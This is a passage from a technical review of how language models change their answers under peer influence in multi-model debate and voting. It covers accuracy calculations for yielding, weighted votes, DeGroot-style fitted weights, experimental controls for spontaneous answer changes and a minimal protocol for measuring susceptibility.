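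With two options, a model that switches 30% of the time when contradicted, whether or not it is right, has a resistance of 0.7 and a receptivity of 0.3. The two numbers add up to one for any model that switches equally often when right and when wrong. A higher sum means that the model switches more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose model A is right on 80% of yes/no questions and its peer B on 60%, with independent errors. They disagree on 44% of questions:

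- On 32%, A is right and B is wrong, so A can only lose by switching.
- On 12%, A is wrong and B is right, so A can only gain.

If A switches only when B contradicts it, the change in its accuracy is

0.12 × receptivity − 0.32 × (1 − resistance)

With a resistance of 0.8, A gives up 20% of its contradicted right answers, which lowers its accuracy by 0.064. It needs a receptivity of at least 0.53 to offset this loss. If its resistance is below 0.625, no receptivity is high enough to offset the loss.

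For any two accuracies a and b, A gains if

receptivity / (1 − resistance) > [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The right side is A's odds of being right divided by B's, which here is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. When B revises instead, the ratio is B's odds divided by A's. If B's resistance is 0.8, a receptivity of only 0.075 is enough to keep its accuracy from falling. The same receptivity and resistance can therefore make the stronger model less accurate and the weaker one more accurate.

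*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) derives the condition for an assistant that always contradicts the model. Such an assistant's disagreement provides no information about the truth, like that of a peer that is right half the time, so B's odds become 1 and the requirement rises to A's own odds. A model with 90% accuracy would have to reverse its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones. When the contradiction came from a supposed specialist, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model they tested that met its requirement.

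The required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that loses more than one in nineteen of its right answers ends up less accurate even if it corrects every mistake.

Reitich also gives a real case with two models of very unequal accuracy. Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected all 81. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, rising from 34.6% to 85.2% and overtaking Llama. These rates don't exactly measure resistance and receptivity, because they include answers where the peer agreed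 with the model.

Researchers have to track individual answers to measure how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, because accuracy before and after an exchange is not enough to determine these two rates. In an experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 reconsidered its own answers to 200 problems, and the number it had right fell from 191 to 183. Those totals are consistent with GPT-4 correcting any number of its nine wrong answers, from none to all.

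A model that knows which questions it finds hard can yield selectively without judging the peer's answer. Suppose A's 80% accuracy is an average of 90% on three quarters of the questions and 50% on the rest, while B is right on 60% of both kinds. If A keeps its answers on the easier questions and adopts B's on the harder ones, its accuracy rises to 82.5%. Its resistance is then 0.84 and its receptivity 0.63, above the 0.42 it needs to gain from yielding. A gains by yielding to a model that is less accurate overall, but only because B is more accurate on the harder questions.

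Repeated rounds can undo the gain from the first. If A's resistance and receptivity are both 0.8 in every round and B never changes its answers, A's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.832 after one round, returns to 0.8 after two, falls to 0.763 after three and eventually falls to B's 0.6. A soon runs out of mistakes that B can correct, but it keeps losing right answers, and once it agrees with B it doesn't change again. A model that reconsiders its own answers without a peer can recover a right answer it has lost. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. If the model keeps a share k of its right answers in each round and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy settles at c / (1 − k + c). With both shares at 0.8, A would stay at 0.8.

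### A vote among three

Suppose a third model, C, is also right on 60% of questions. The majority is right when all three models are right (0.288), when A and exactly one other are right (0.384), or when only B and C are right (0.072). These probabilities add up to 0.744, so the vote is already less accurate than A alone before any exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

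Weighting the votes by accuracy fixes this. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes the standard result, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. For independent voters of known accuracy, the best rule weights each voter by the logarithm of its odds of being right. A's weight is 1.39 and the others' weights are 0.41 each, so A outvotes the other two combined and the group's accuracy is 0.8.

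What an exchange does to these scores depends on when A yields:

| What happens in the exchange | Majority vote | Accuracy-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes an answer | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| A yields only when B and C agree against it | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| A switches half the time when B and C are split | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| B copies A | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When B and C agree against A, they already have a majority, so A changes only the margin by joining them. The weighted vote becomes less accurate because it depended on A keeping its own answer.

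When B and C are split, A has the deciding vote. This happens on 48% of questions, and A is right on 80% of them. If A switches its answer at random with probability s, its accuracy on these questions falls by 0.6s, which lowers the majority vote's overall accuracy by 0.48 × 0.6s = 0.288s. The harm done by an accurate but easily swayed model therefore depends on the voting rule and on which peers the model yields to. Yielding to B and C when they agree doesn't change the majority vote, but yielding to the one that disagrees with A when they are split can make the vote much less accurate.

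When B and C agree on a different answer, A should yield only if their combined odds of being right exceed its own. For independent peers the odds multiply, so B and C together have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, against A's 4, and A should keep its answer. If B and C were each right 70% of the time, their combined odds would be 5.4, and joining them would raise A's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.826. Yielding helps once each peer's accuracy passes two thirds. But if C merely copies B, its agreement adds no evidence. At 70% accuracy the pair's odds are then 2.3, so A should keep its answer.

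Agreement between two peers is better evidence when a question has four options rather than two, because wrong peers often give different wrong answers. If B and C are right 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, yielding to them whenever they agree raises A's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.829. With two options, the same behaviour lowered it to 0.744. The gain disappears if B and C choose the same wrong answer on more than 56% of the questions they both get wrong. Models with similar training may well exceed that rate on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer.

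In larger groups, a weighted vote can be more accurate than any single member. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, repeats an example by Shapley and Grofman with two voters of accuracy 0.9 and three of 0.6. A simple majority vote has an accuracy of 0.877, compared with 0.9 for either of the best voters alone. A suitably weighted vote reaches 0.927, because the three weaker voters decide the outcome when the two stronger ones disagree. If all five first adopted the majority's answer, the weighted vote's accuracy would also be 0.877, because weights have no effect when all the votes are the same.

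### How exchange enlarges a majority

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, show that when people exchange answers, the initial majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. They argue that people in the majority rarely switch because most of the answers they see agree with their own, while people in the minority switch more often. People who are right are usually not stubborn enough to reverse this. A confident person in the minority may still be more likely to switch than an unsure person in the majority. The minority could reverse the trend if its members got more attention, but against a 60% majority, the average minority member would need more than 1.5 times the attention that a majority member gets.

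In one experiment, each of 60 groups of 20 people answered a factual question with two options, such as whether a quantity was above or below a given number, and revised twice after seeing the others' votes. In the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. The remaining group started evenly split. People who were wrong revised more often than people who were right, 21% against 13%. In the earlier experiments with numerical estimates, a similar link between error and revision went with more accurate averages, but here the groups that started with a wrong majority still became less accurate on average.

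These figures measure how many members were right, not whether the group's decision was right. In one group, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%. A majority vote would have returned the same wrong answer both times, just as A's switch to a united pair left the result unchanged. But the nearly even split would have warned anyone relying on the answer, while the larger majority made the group look confident. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found something similar in debates between copies of a language model, where unanimous wrong answers became 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies reconsidered alone.

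Majorities need not grow in every kind of exchange. In the theory of Choi and colleagues, each peer answer a model sees adds one unit to its belief in that option. A majority then influences models only in proportion to its size, so it has no built-in tendency to grow. It tends to grow only if models follow it more than proportionally. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) provides some evidence that they do. Models that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, while a wrong majority suppressed corrections.

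Exchanging numerical estimates before a vote can make the vote less accurate even as the average estimate improves. This can happen even though a number can show doubt that a yes/no answer hides. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith take an example from the 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, in which a group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After the exchange, the average estimate rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth. But if the question had been whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share wrongly answering yes would have risen from 74% to 84%. A revised estimate changes a vote only if it crosses 600, so many low estimates could rise without changing a vote, while some of the high ones fell below 600 as they moved towards the rest.

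When a group converges, its majority generally grows unless the threshold lies between the initial median and the value on which the group converges. In that case, a correct majority can become a wrong one. Suppose three models estimate a meal at 610, 620 and 200 calories, and the true value is above 600. Two of the three are on the correct side of the threshold, and the average is 477. Suppose also that the third model, the least accurate, is 1.5 times as susceptible as the others, and that each model pays equal attention to every other. This pattern of susceptibility helps averages, and the group settles at 511, closer to the truth than the initial average. But all three models are now below 600, so the correct two-to-one vote has become a unanimous wrong one.

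Becker, Guilbeault and Smith checked their rule against three published sets of experiments by trying 99 possible thresholds for each group and question. The rule correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases, and was least reliable when the threshold was near the median. Majorities behaved in much the same way in the one set where people could also discuss the question freely in a text chat and see how confident the others were. The analysis covers only questions with two options, so it doesn't show what happens on the four-option tests common for language models, where the largest group may hold less than half of the votes.

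## Estimating how much weight a model gives its peers

The calculations so far treated each model's susceptibility as known. The method for estimating it depends on whether the model's answers are numbers, probabilities or choices from a list. Language models also often change their answers without seeing their peers' answers, and every method has to account for this.

### Shift divided by gap

Psychologists have measured this weight in people since at least the 1990s. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

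(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

or the shift divided by the gap. In a single exchange with one peer, this is the DeGroot susceptibility.

People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. This weight depends on how the experimenter describes the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice.

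Answers vary from run to run, so an estimate needs many questions. The obvious way to combine them is to average the ratios, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose a model answers three questions:

| Gap | Shift | Shift divided by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −5 | −0.50 |
| −20 | −10 | 0.50 |

The mean ratio is 0.25. The least-squares weight is the value of w that makes the squared differences between the actual shifts and w × gap as small as possible:

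w = Σ(gap × shift) / Σ(gap²) = (1200 − 50 + 200) / (1600 + 100 + 400) = 0.64

The second question causes most of the disagreement. A random change of 5 in the final answer changes the ratio by 0.5 when the gap is 10, but by 0.125 when the gap is 40. The simple mean gives both ratios equal weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) show that least squares also averages the ratios, but weights each one by its squared gap. Here the three ratios get 76%, 5% and 19% of the weight.

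The choice of method matters in real data too. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people make forecasts, such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, and revise them after advice from a supposed company AI, personal AI or human expert. Least squares gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. When the researchers instead averaged the ratios for each person and then across people, they got 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, so the source with the highest weight by one method had the lowest by the other. (The differences between sources were within the margin of error either way.)

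Excluding gaps below ten units barely changed the averages, so small gaps don't explain this discrepancy. More likely, people moved a larger fraction of the way when the gap was large, or the people with large gaps were easier to influence. In either case, least squares mostly reflects the large gaps, and neither number describes all the questions. Jayles and colleagues also found that people gave distant answers more weight, but *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes evidence that people ignore the most distant advice and average the rest. It is therefore worth estimating the weight separately for small and large gaps before reporting a single figure.

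Squaring the gaps also gives questions with larger answers more influence on the estimate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from each of 14 photographs, saw one another's numbers and estimated again, which provides all the answers the formula uses. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. If gaps grow in proportion to the count, the fullest jar gets about 240 times the weight of the emptiest. Taking logarithms of the answers before computing the gaps avoids this.

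Studies of people often set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* did so for 2.67% of its observations, which is too few to matter much. When a language model's answers fluctuate randomly, the same practice can make the model appear influenced by its peers when it isn't. For example, a model that ignores its peers might produce ratios of −0.2 and 0.2 equally often. Setting the negative ratios to 0 raises the average from 0 to 0.1.

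Even a correct average weight doesn't show whether a model combines the two estimates or chooses one of them. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments in which people chose one of the two estimates in nearly half of all cases. A model with an average weight of 0.3 might move 30% of the way to its peer's estimate every time, or it might copy its peer on three questions in ten and ignore it on the rest. If model A from the earlier examples has an error variance of 1, and its peer's errors are independent with a variance of 2, moving 30% of the way every time lowers A's error variance to 0.67, while copying on three questions in ten raises it to 1.3.

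With several peers, the regression has one gap and one weight for each peer, and the weights add up to the susceptibility. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed people both AI sources at once, the weights were 0.37 and 0.28, so the susceptibility was 0.65. The regression can separate the peers' weights only if their answers vary independently. If two peers always agree, it can estimate only their combined weight, but that is enough to calculate susceptibility.

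### Changes in probability

A model can become much less sure of its answer without changing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured such changes in confidence and compared them with what probability theory prescribes.

The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then gave another model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and reported that this other model agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or gave no answer. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely. The second prompt also either showed the tested model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

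Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answer letters. They first used 40,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right. They calculated the ideal response with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the model's odds of being right by the adviser's odds when the two agree and divides them by the adviser's odds when they disagree. If a model is 80% confident, its odds are 4. An opposing adviser with 70% accuracy has odds of 2.33, so the model's odds should fall to 1.71, or a confidence of 63%.

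When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average. For agreeing advice, the ratio was 1.1. In the example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

Seeing its own first answer made Gemma much less likely to change it:

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
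|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average confidence minus ideal confidence, after opposing advice | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Gemma therefore seems to be swayed far too much when its first answer is hidden and slightly too little when that answer is shown. Even when the answer was shown, opposing advice had about twice the ideal effect after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. That boost and the excess effect of the advice largely offset each other.

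The boost depended on whether the prompt presented the first answer as the model's own. When the prompt attributed that answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. An experiment to estimate self-weight must therefore make clear which answer is the model's own. A peer weight measured with that answer hidden would probably be too high for a debate in which models can see their own earlier answers.

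The reported averages imply that the model changes its answer about 12% of the time even when its first answer is hidden and it receives no advice. These changes come from random variation and small differences in the prompt. Gemma never changed its answer when it saw its own first answer and received no advice.

Gemma's response to opposing advice also had a sharp confidence threshold. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was 50% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. On a question with two options, that advice is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. The threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. The average effect of advice therefore depends heavily on how many questions Gemma answers with confidence below the threshold.

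A ratio of actual to ideal change has the same weakness as weight of advice. The ideal change is zero for an adviser at 50% and very small when the model is almost certain, so random variation can make the ratio enormous. Regressing the actual changes on the ideal ones would give these cases less influence.

The ratio also differs from a DeGroot weight. If a model is 80% confident and an independent peer with 70% accuracy agrees, Bayes' rule raises the model's confidence to 90%, whereas DeGroot averaging of 80% and 70% would lower it. A ratio of one means that the model gives the advice exactly the weight that the advice's accuracy warrants, while a susceptibility of one means that the model gives its own answer no weight.

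This approach requires access to a model's answer probabilities, which Kumaran and colleagues couldn't obtain for OpenAI's o1-preview. Where probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Guo and colleagues did. With 50 repetitions, an estimate of a true probability of 80% is typically off by about six percentage points, so this method works better for averages over many questions than for a single question. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their numbers may not apply to current models.

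### Fitting a whole conversation

In principle, a long conversation could reveal who influences whom as well as how much. He and colleagues tried to recover the full table of weights, W, from 20 rounds of discussion among five models. For the DeGroot model, they looked for the W that minimises

Σₜ ‖x(t+1) − Wx(t)‖²

with no negative weights and with each row adding up to one. The double bars stand for the length of the list of prediction errors, so the sum adds up the squared errors of all models in all rounds. For the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they also fitted λ, which is one minus the anchoring weight.

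The models discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?", where Noah is fictional. Each model started from an assigned stance between strongly negative and strongly positive, and in each round it wrote a post of under 100 words. A separate program, trained on Twitter posts, converted each post into a sentiment score. The estimates for groups of five copies were as follows, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

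| | DeGroot self-weight | DeGroot susceptibility | Friedkin-Johnsen λ | Friedkin-Johnsen self-weight | Weight on peers' current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

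He and colleagues call λ susceptibility, and by that definition all five models are highly susceptible, with values from 0.82 to 0.98. The weight on peers' current answers is lower, and the models' ranking by this weight depends on which equation is fitted. Qwen 2.5 gives its peers the least weight in the DeGroot fit but the second most in the Friedkin-Johnsen fit. Part of this change may again come from the different prompts in the two sets of runs.

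The DeGroot self-weights average 0.23, close to the 0.20 of a model that treats all five posts equally. This roughly matches the prompt's instruction to combine the others' messages with the model's own previous opinions. A model that has no information about Noah also has no reason to keep a stance the experimenter assigned. These weights may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same models would behave on a question where they have some relevant information.

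A more basic problem is that highly susceptible groups agree quickly, and once they agree, further rounds give no information about the weights. If all five models give the same score, every W whose rows add up to one predicts the same score again. Suppose each model has a susceptibility of 0.66 and divides it equally among its four peers. The differences between the models shrink to 17.5% of their original size after one round, 3% after two and 0.5% after three. With a susceptibility of 0.8, they disappear after one round. So 20 rounds may contain only one or two useful observations per model, too few to determine four independent weights.

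Random variation in the later rounds can help in estimating the weights if it reflects real changes in the posts, because the other models read the posts and may respond to those changes. Variation that comes from the sentiment program only adds noise. A close fit is also weak evidence that the estimated weights are right. DeepSeek V3 had by far the smallest errors, but a group that agreed early and kept agreeing would have small errors under almost any weights.

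The estimates for a mixed group, with one copy of each model, seem to rest on too little data. Seven of the 25 weights are exactly zero in the DeGroot fit, as are ten of the 25 in the Friedkin-Johnsen fit. DeepSeek V3's weight on Qwen 2.5 is 0.76 in the DeGroot fit and zero in the Friedkin-Johnsen fit. He and colleagues report no margins of error. Each model also had only one starting stance, so the effect of the model itself can't be separated from the effect of its stance, which for DeepSeek was strongly positive. They acknowledge that other starting positions could give different patterns.

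Converting text into numbers introduces further errors. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how faithfully models' written opinions conveyed known positions. The opinions written by two GPT-5.4 models read as more extreme than the known positions in both directions, those by Llama 4 Scout as more negative throughout, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as more extreme on the negative side. In groups that followed the DeGroot rule, the lopsided distortions built up over the rounds and led to a wrong consensus. Anchoring to the first answer limited this error. Such distortions could easily be mistaken for influence or stubbornness in a fitted W.

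Models that share a leaning may also move in the same direction without influencing each other. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the answers a model can see and those that change its belief, and we can't reliably tell the two apart from a conversation without a control group. Probine and colleagues add that a fitted W reflects both the models' behaviour and the particular network they were in. It is safer to hold the network fixed and estimate only a few numbers that describe how each model responds.

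### Counting switches

For answers chosen from a list, most researchers count how often a model switches its answer. This leaves out how far the model's confidence moved. A model whose confidence falls from 90% to 60% isn't counted because it keeps its answer, while one that falls only from 52% to 48% is counted because it switches.

Some counts measure how often a model agrees with its peers, not how often it changes its answer. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had another model argue for each option in turn and recorded how often the answering model chose the recommended option, regardless of what it would have chosen alone. On a four-option question, a model that ignores every argument still scores 25%, because one of the four arguments supports its own answer.

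The more serious difficulty is that models switch when nobody contradicts them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this directly. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

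| What the model saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| No peer answers | 37.0% |
| The four peers' answers | 46.9% |
| The peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

The model changed 46.9% of its answers when it saw its peers' answers, and about ten percentage points fewer when it did not. An experiment without the no-peer condition would have attributed all the changes to the peers. However, the ten-point difference understates the peers' influence, because they also prevented changes. Of the 1,923 answers that changed without peers, 581 stayed the same when the model saw the peers' answers.

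Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the question was repeated without peers. After seeing its peers' answers, the model switched to one of them in 960 of these cases (29.3%). They call this strict conformity. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. This definition can still count chance changes as conformity, because an unstable answer can survive a single repetition by luck and then change to one that a peer happened to give. Several repetitions without peers would show how often this happens.

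Models differ widely in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 12% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often, 48% of the time, when it saw its peers' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give its peers a negative influence. Its rate of strict conformity is 39%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

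Strict conformity is still not a DeGroot weight, because it depends on how many peers disagree. If a model had a fixed weight, the share of right answers it gives up would be proportional to the share of peers who contradict it. The last column of this table, which divides one by the other, would then be constant:

| Peers who contradict GPT-4o's right answer | Right answers given up | Divided by the share of contradicting peers |
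|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 68.4% | 0.68 |
| 3 of 4 | 41.6% | 0.55 |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 0.45 |
| 1 of 4 | 6.3% | 0.25 |

Part of the decline may occur because GPT-4o is less sure of answers that none of its copies share. In any case, a switch rate applies only to the group size and level of disagreement at which it was measured.

### Separating influence from other changes

Asking the model again without peers only works as a control if the wording otherwise matches the prompt with peers. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues told it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. If only the prompt with peers includes an instruction to reconsider, the effect of that instruction will look like peer influence.

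Models should also use the same amount of computation with and without peers. On the questions where copies disagreed, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 45.9% after the models read one another's reasoning. But it rose to 42.2% when they answered again alone, so more than half of the gain required no peers. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time under both methods, although reading peers' reasoning used 57% more text. Showing only the peers' answers used about 1% more text than answering alone, so it gives a much cleaner comparison.

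The weight a model gives a peer's answer can depend on the text that comes with it, even if that text contains no argument. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a wrong answer from one peer on 500 cases, which they had selected because the model seemed likely to give in. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it appeared alone, 78% when it came with generic text that did not help solve the problem, and 87% when it came with plausible but wrong reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text had less effect than simply asserting that the answer was correct.

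In nearly half of those cases, the prompt assigned GPT-4o a correct first answer that it hadn't given, which may have made switching more likely. On a very easy task, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma dropped 74.5% of wrong answers that the prompt falsely attributed to it, but changed 8.8% of its own.

A control without peers measures how often answers change, but real peers' answers create another problem. They tend to be closer to the truth on easy questions, and so do a model's second thoughts. The model can then move towards its peers without being influenced by them. Choosing the peers' answers at random solves this. Suppose a model first answers 60, would answer 80 if asked again alone, and gives its peer a weight of 0.3:

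- If it sees a peer's 90, it answers 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83, and shift divided by gap gives 0.77.
- If it sees a peer's 30, it answers 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65, and shift divided by gap gives −0.17.

Neither ratio is close to 0.3. But dividing the difference between the two final answers (18) by the difference between the two peer answers (60) gives exactly 0.3, because subtracting one final answer from the other cancels out the model's own reconsideration.

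Hao and colleagues used a similar design for multiple-choice questions. They took 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and varied only how many of four peers gave the right answer. Its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Ordinary exchanges between the copies would have provided few examples with three correct peers. Among the wrong answers that were stable without peers, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% had a correct majority.

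Constructed peers also help when models rarely disagree. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions. Copies of Llama 3 8B disagreed on 67, and Hao and colleagues dropped that model because too few cases remained.

Some models rarely change their answers spontaneously. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), six GPT-6 and Claude models had the chance to revise numerical estimates. Without any request to change them, they raised 3.7% of their estimates and lowered none. When a peer asked for a higher estimate, the share of upward revisions rose by 15.2 percentage points. Three smaller open models never changed an estimate without a request. The control is needed to tell whether a given model behaves like these or like Qwen3-Plus.

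### A minimal protocol

These results suggest a fairly simple experiment for estimating one model's susceptibility on one type of question:

1. Choose at least 100 questions with numerical answers. If the answers differ greatly in size, take logarithms.
2. Record the model's first answer to each question. Use it in every later prompt, and say that it is the model's own.
3. Collect real answers from other models, so that none looks absurd. For each question, draw two different sets of peer answers at random, with the same number of peers in each.
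4. Ask the model for a final answer three times in separate conversations: once with each set of peer answers and once with none. Keep the wording and the amount of text as similar as possible, randomise the order of the peers, and leave out their reasoning. *Human aversion?* (2025), a study of how GPT-4 uses advice, varied the order because language models may favour whatever comes first.
5. For each question, calculate D, the difference between the averages of the two sets of peer answers, and F, the difference between the two final answers that followed them. The susceptibility is Σ(D × F) / Σ(D²).
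6. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions. Report the weight for small and large gaps, how often the model copied a peer outright, and how much its answers changed without peers.

If the model's final answers vary randomly by about 10 and the two peer averages differ by 20, 100 questions give a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a susceptibility of 0.2 from one of 0.6, but not from one of 0.3. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. To compare several models, researchers can give them all the same questions and peer answers and estimate their weights together. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose a regression of this type for research on human advice taking, in which individual weights vary around a common average.

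The same design works for multiple-choice questions, with the probability of each option in place of the numerical answer. If only the chosen options are available, it is better to report resistance and receptivity separately for each number of contradicting peers than to convert them into a single weight.

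## How well averaging describes language models

A regression returns a weight for any set of answers, whether or not the model that gave them was averaging. If a model revises by averaging, its new answer lies between its old answer and its peers' answers, and the answer a group settles on depends on its members' initial answers. Experiments with language models contradict both predictions in some settings and roughly match them in others.

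### Groups that agree in the wrong place

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The agents were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with its own instructions. The prompts gave each agent a starting stance and told it to put a weight of 60% or 80% on its own previous opinion and divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate model scored how strongly each message supported or opposed the subject. The weights and starting stances determined the DeGroot model's prediction of where each group would end.

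The agents came to agree. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. But the DeGroot prediction missed the final opinions by 0.32 on average. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, about the same as random guessing (33%). Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, and groups that began against it stayed against it. On veganism, opinions drifted towards being in favour instead. Different weights would be unlikely to fix the prediction, because averaging can move a group with a large majority in favour to "against" only if the few opponents hold most of the influence.

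The DeGroot model did predict how fast the agents would agree. In the model, disagreement shrinks each round by a factor of roughly |λ₂|, the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value, so it halves about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds. The measured halving times closely matched this formula.

A small addition to the update can account for both results. Suppose each agent also feels a slight pull, with weight β, towards an opinion b that the model favours on the topic:

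x(t+1) = (1 − β)Wx(t) + βb

If |λ₂| is 0.8 and β is 0.05, disagreement halves every 2.5 rounds, compared with every 3.1 rounds without the pull toward b. That difference would be hard to notice. The starting opinions still make up 86% of the answer after three rounds, but less than 2% after 80 rounds, with b making up the rest. A pull this weak therefore largely determines the outcome of a long discussion but matters much less in a typical, much shorter debate between models.

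Probine and colleagues measured such a pull directly in simulated networks of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, and the researchers scored each post by its similarity to reference texts for and against. They then added components to the update equation one at a time and tested each version on held-out runs. A pull towards the agent's first opinion barely improved on plain DeGroot averaging, and extra weight for like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few percent at most. A pull towards a fixed opinion on the topic cut the error in the predicted group average by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. Gemma's gains lay in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly. For several combinations of model and topic, the most accurate equation left out the neighbours.

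The fitted weights for two of the topics show how little the neighbours could matter:

| Model and topic | Own current opinion | Neighbours | First opinion | Built-in leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
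| Qwen 3, gun control | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.22 |

One minus the self-weight lies between 0.32 and 0.40 in every row, while the weight on neighbours varies from 0.004 to 0.17. So once a model has a leaning of its own, one minus the self-weight no longer measures susceptibility, and the weight on peers has to be estimated directly. Probine and colleagues warn that the estimated leaning could reflect the prompts and quirks of the scoring method as well as the model itself. The tiny weight on the first opinion is surprising, since the prompts kept reminding the agents of their initial stance.

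### Drift towards agreement

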